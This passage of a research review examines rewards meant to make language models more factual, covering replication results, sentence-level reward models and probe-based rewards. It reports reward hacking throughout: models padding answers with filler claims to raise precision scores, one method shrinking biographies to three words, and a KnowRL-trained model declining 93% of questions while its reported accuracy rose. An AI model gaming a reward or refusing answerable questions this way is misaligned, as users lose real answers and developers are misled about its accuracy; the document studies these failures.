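In principle the reward is strict about false side-claims, but its evidence is likely to be thinnest for them. To save time, the researchers collected web pages for each request in advance by searching for the content of an existing reference answer. If that answer covered only scattering, the pages might not mention Rayleigh's prize. In that case, a chatbot that wrongly said the prize was for Chemistry would still receive a reward of 1, because the checker looks for contradictions and doesn't require support.

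### Repeating the training

Published gains of this kind have proved hard to reproduce. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five methods for making models more factual, including the one from Meta, and used each to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They graded long answers with VeriScore and short ones with GPT-4o. None of the five methods substantially improved on the original model.

For the Meta method, precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, compared with a published rise from 25.9% to 47.1%. The number of supported claims fell. This run used about a tenth of the original training steps and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. That lighter training was not enough to reproduce the published gain, and it is still unknown whether the full training would.

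The repeat is more informative about what the reward encourages. The Meta reward rose with the number of filler claims, which appeared in about two-fifths of the long answers. The relevance term didn't prevent this because it was at most 0.1, while the precision term could approach 1.

In an early run without the relevance term, the model was asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. It apologised for having no information about him, explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term, the same as an answer with 14 supported claims out of 14. An honest attempt with 2 supported claims out of 10 would have scored 0.18, so the model gains most from filler when it knows least about the subject.

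Another of the five methods, FAITH, reduced the average biography from 274 words to 3. It had the highest precision of the five on biographies, at 37.4%, while averaging 0.4 supported claims per answer. Amatya and colleagues attribute this mainly to its supervised stage, which used very short example answers.

A model trained with a method called KnowRL can exploit the reward by refusing to answer. For short questions, the reward is 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns 3p − 1 on average, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two-thirds. With some training settings, the model learned to decline almost everything. The version the developers released declined 93% of 500 short factual questions and got two right, down from nine before training. Its official accuracy still rose, from 2.0% to 5.7%,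 because that measure leaves out the questions it declined.

A fourth method, FLAME, builds preference pairs by ranking answers to factual questions by their precision. Amatya and colleagues repeated it with Llama 2 70B, the largest model FLAME's developers had used. FLAME again improved precision on biographies, to 54.2% from 51.6% with ordinary preference training. But GPT-4 Turbo preferred the FLAME version's answers to the ordinary version's only 37.7% of the time. The original paper had reported 51.2%, and so no loss of helpfulness. The replication used substitute reward models and a newer judge, which may explain some of the difference.

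Amatya and colleagues also scored every method's answers with every method's reward. The five rewards disagreed, though they should have roughly agreed if they all measured factual accuracy. FLAME's reward ranked the original model's answers above FLAME's own, while the KnowRL and FAITH rewards favoured FLAME's answers. The Meta reward scored the answers of the model trained on it highest, but only because all the others failed its format check. The researchers conclude that the rewards reflected length, format or brevity.

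Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning, as with Naboulsi's citations. Adding the reward-based stage changed precision on long answers by less than three percentage points. The number of asides a model writes may therefore depend at least as much on the examples it imitates as on the reward, though a longer run might increase the reward's effect.

### Scoring sentences

Scoring each sentence is coarser than checking individual claims but finer than giving the whole answer one mark. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, built a sentence-level reward model at Tencent from queries to the company's search engine. Annotators first marked whether each sentence agreed with the documents supplied, then used any sources they liked to decide whether it was true. The documents can mislead, as in one of the paper's examples, where an answer says George Orwell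 wrote *1984* in 1949, based on a page that correctly gives 1949 as the year of publication.

Their model was better at finding wrong sentences than one trained on whole-answer scores, but still not good at it. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged sentences that were wrong with the share of wrong sentences it flagged, was 0.34, against 0.26 for the whole-answer model. Errors were rare in the data. When the researchers continued training with a reward only for correct verdicts, the model got worse at finding errors, so they had to add an extra reward for catching them. A judge that approves everything can look accurate when most sentences are true, as side-claims in a good answer usually are.

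Ma and colleagues then used the sentence scores and a separate model that rewarded usefulness to train a chatbot. They report gains of up to 30.3% in correctness and 35% in usefulness.

FactAlign, the fifth method that Amatya and colleagues tested, also combines sentence labels with a score for the whole answer. The model its developers released, based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged 12.0 unsupported claims per answer, down from 14.7 before training, and made slightly more supported claims. When Amatya and colleagues used FactAlign to train a smaller model, without some of the original data, the model did worse than before training.

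When the true claim about the effect's name and the false one about the prize are in the same sentence, a single score for that sentence can't separate them. A chatbot penalised for the sentence might learn to correct the claim about the prize or to avoid mentioning Rayleigh.

### Rewards read from internal activity

Checking claims with a web search is slow and expensive, and a model's internal activity may already contain a cheaper signal. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT using probes, which are small classifiers that read that activity. They trained the probes on verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web.

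One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the chatbot has to keep, retract or correct it in a separate exchange. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and the reward is their score multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance. During training, these reward probes use the activity of a frozen copy of the original model, which makes it harder for the chatbot to learn to fool them.

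With the alarms running and the best of 32 attempts used for each correction, the system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Of that reduction, 10 percentage points came from the trained chatbot making fewer errors unprompted, and 13 came from corrections and retractions that resolved an error. The other 35 came from corrections being added to the answer while the chatbot was still writing it, after which it made fewer errors in the text that followed. Running the same alarms with the untrained model reduced false claims by roughly 31%.

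When no corrections were inserted into its answers, the trained chatbot made about as many claims as before (63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6). Gemini chose its answers in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons, so the 10-point improvement didn't come from making fewer claims or giving worse answers. However, Gemini also supplied the verdicts behind the probes and graded the results, so any mistakes it makes consistently would affect both.

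The probes treat an aside like any other claim, so they could flag the one about the prize even in an otherwise excellent answer. But they caught only 56% of false claims, and the chatbot failed to deal properly with 42% of those. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had searched for evidence each time.

Naboulsi's study suggests that such probes may need training for each kind of error. A probe trained on general true and false statements could not separate Tülu 3 8B's real citations from its invented ones. A probe trained on citations would correctly rank a real citation against an invented one about 89% of the time, on questions outside its training data.

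### Whether peripheral errors fell

None of these results separates errors in main claims from errors in peripheral ones. Amatya and colleagues came closest, because they labelled claims for both support and relevance. They reported supported but irrelevant claims and relevant but unsupported ones, but did not separately count claims that were both unsupported and irrelevant. Even that count would miss many side-claims, because their rules treat any fact about a person's life as relevant to a biography.

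By a rough estimate, training in the binary-reward experiment at least halved the number of incorrect peripheral claims in the biographies. Before training, the biographies contained about 21 incorrect claims out of 30. Wanner and colleagues' procedure labelled about 11 of 29 claims as vital in answers to similarly open-ended requests. If the biographies also had about 11 vital claims, then at least 10 of the incorrect claims were peripheral, even if every vital claim was wrong. After training, only five incorrect claims remained in total, so at most five were peripheral.

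The share of vital claims used in this calculation comes from a different model and different questions, and the calculation covers subjects that Qwen3-8B usually got wrong. It also doesn't show that the model's knowledge improved, since the number of correct claims stayed the same. A model that already gets most of its asides right, as in the blue-sky answer, would have far fewer errors to remove, and the same training might mainly teach it to leave out true asides.
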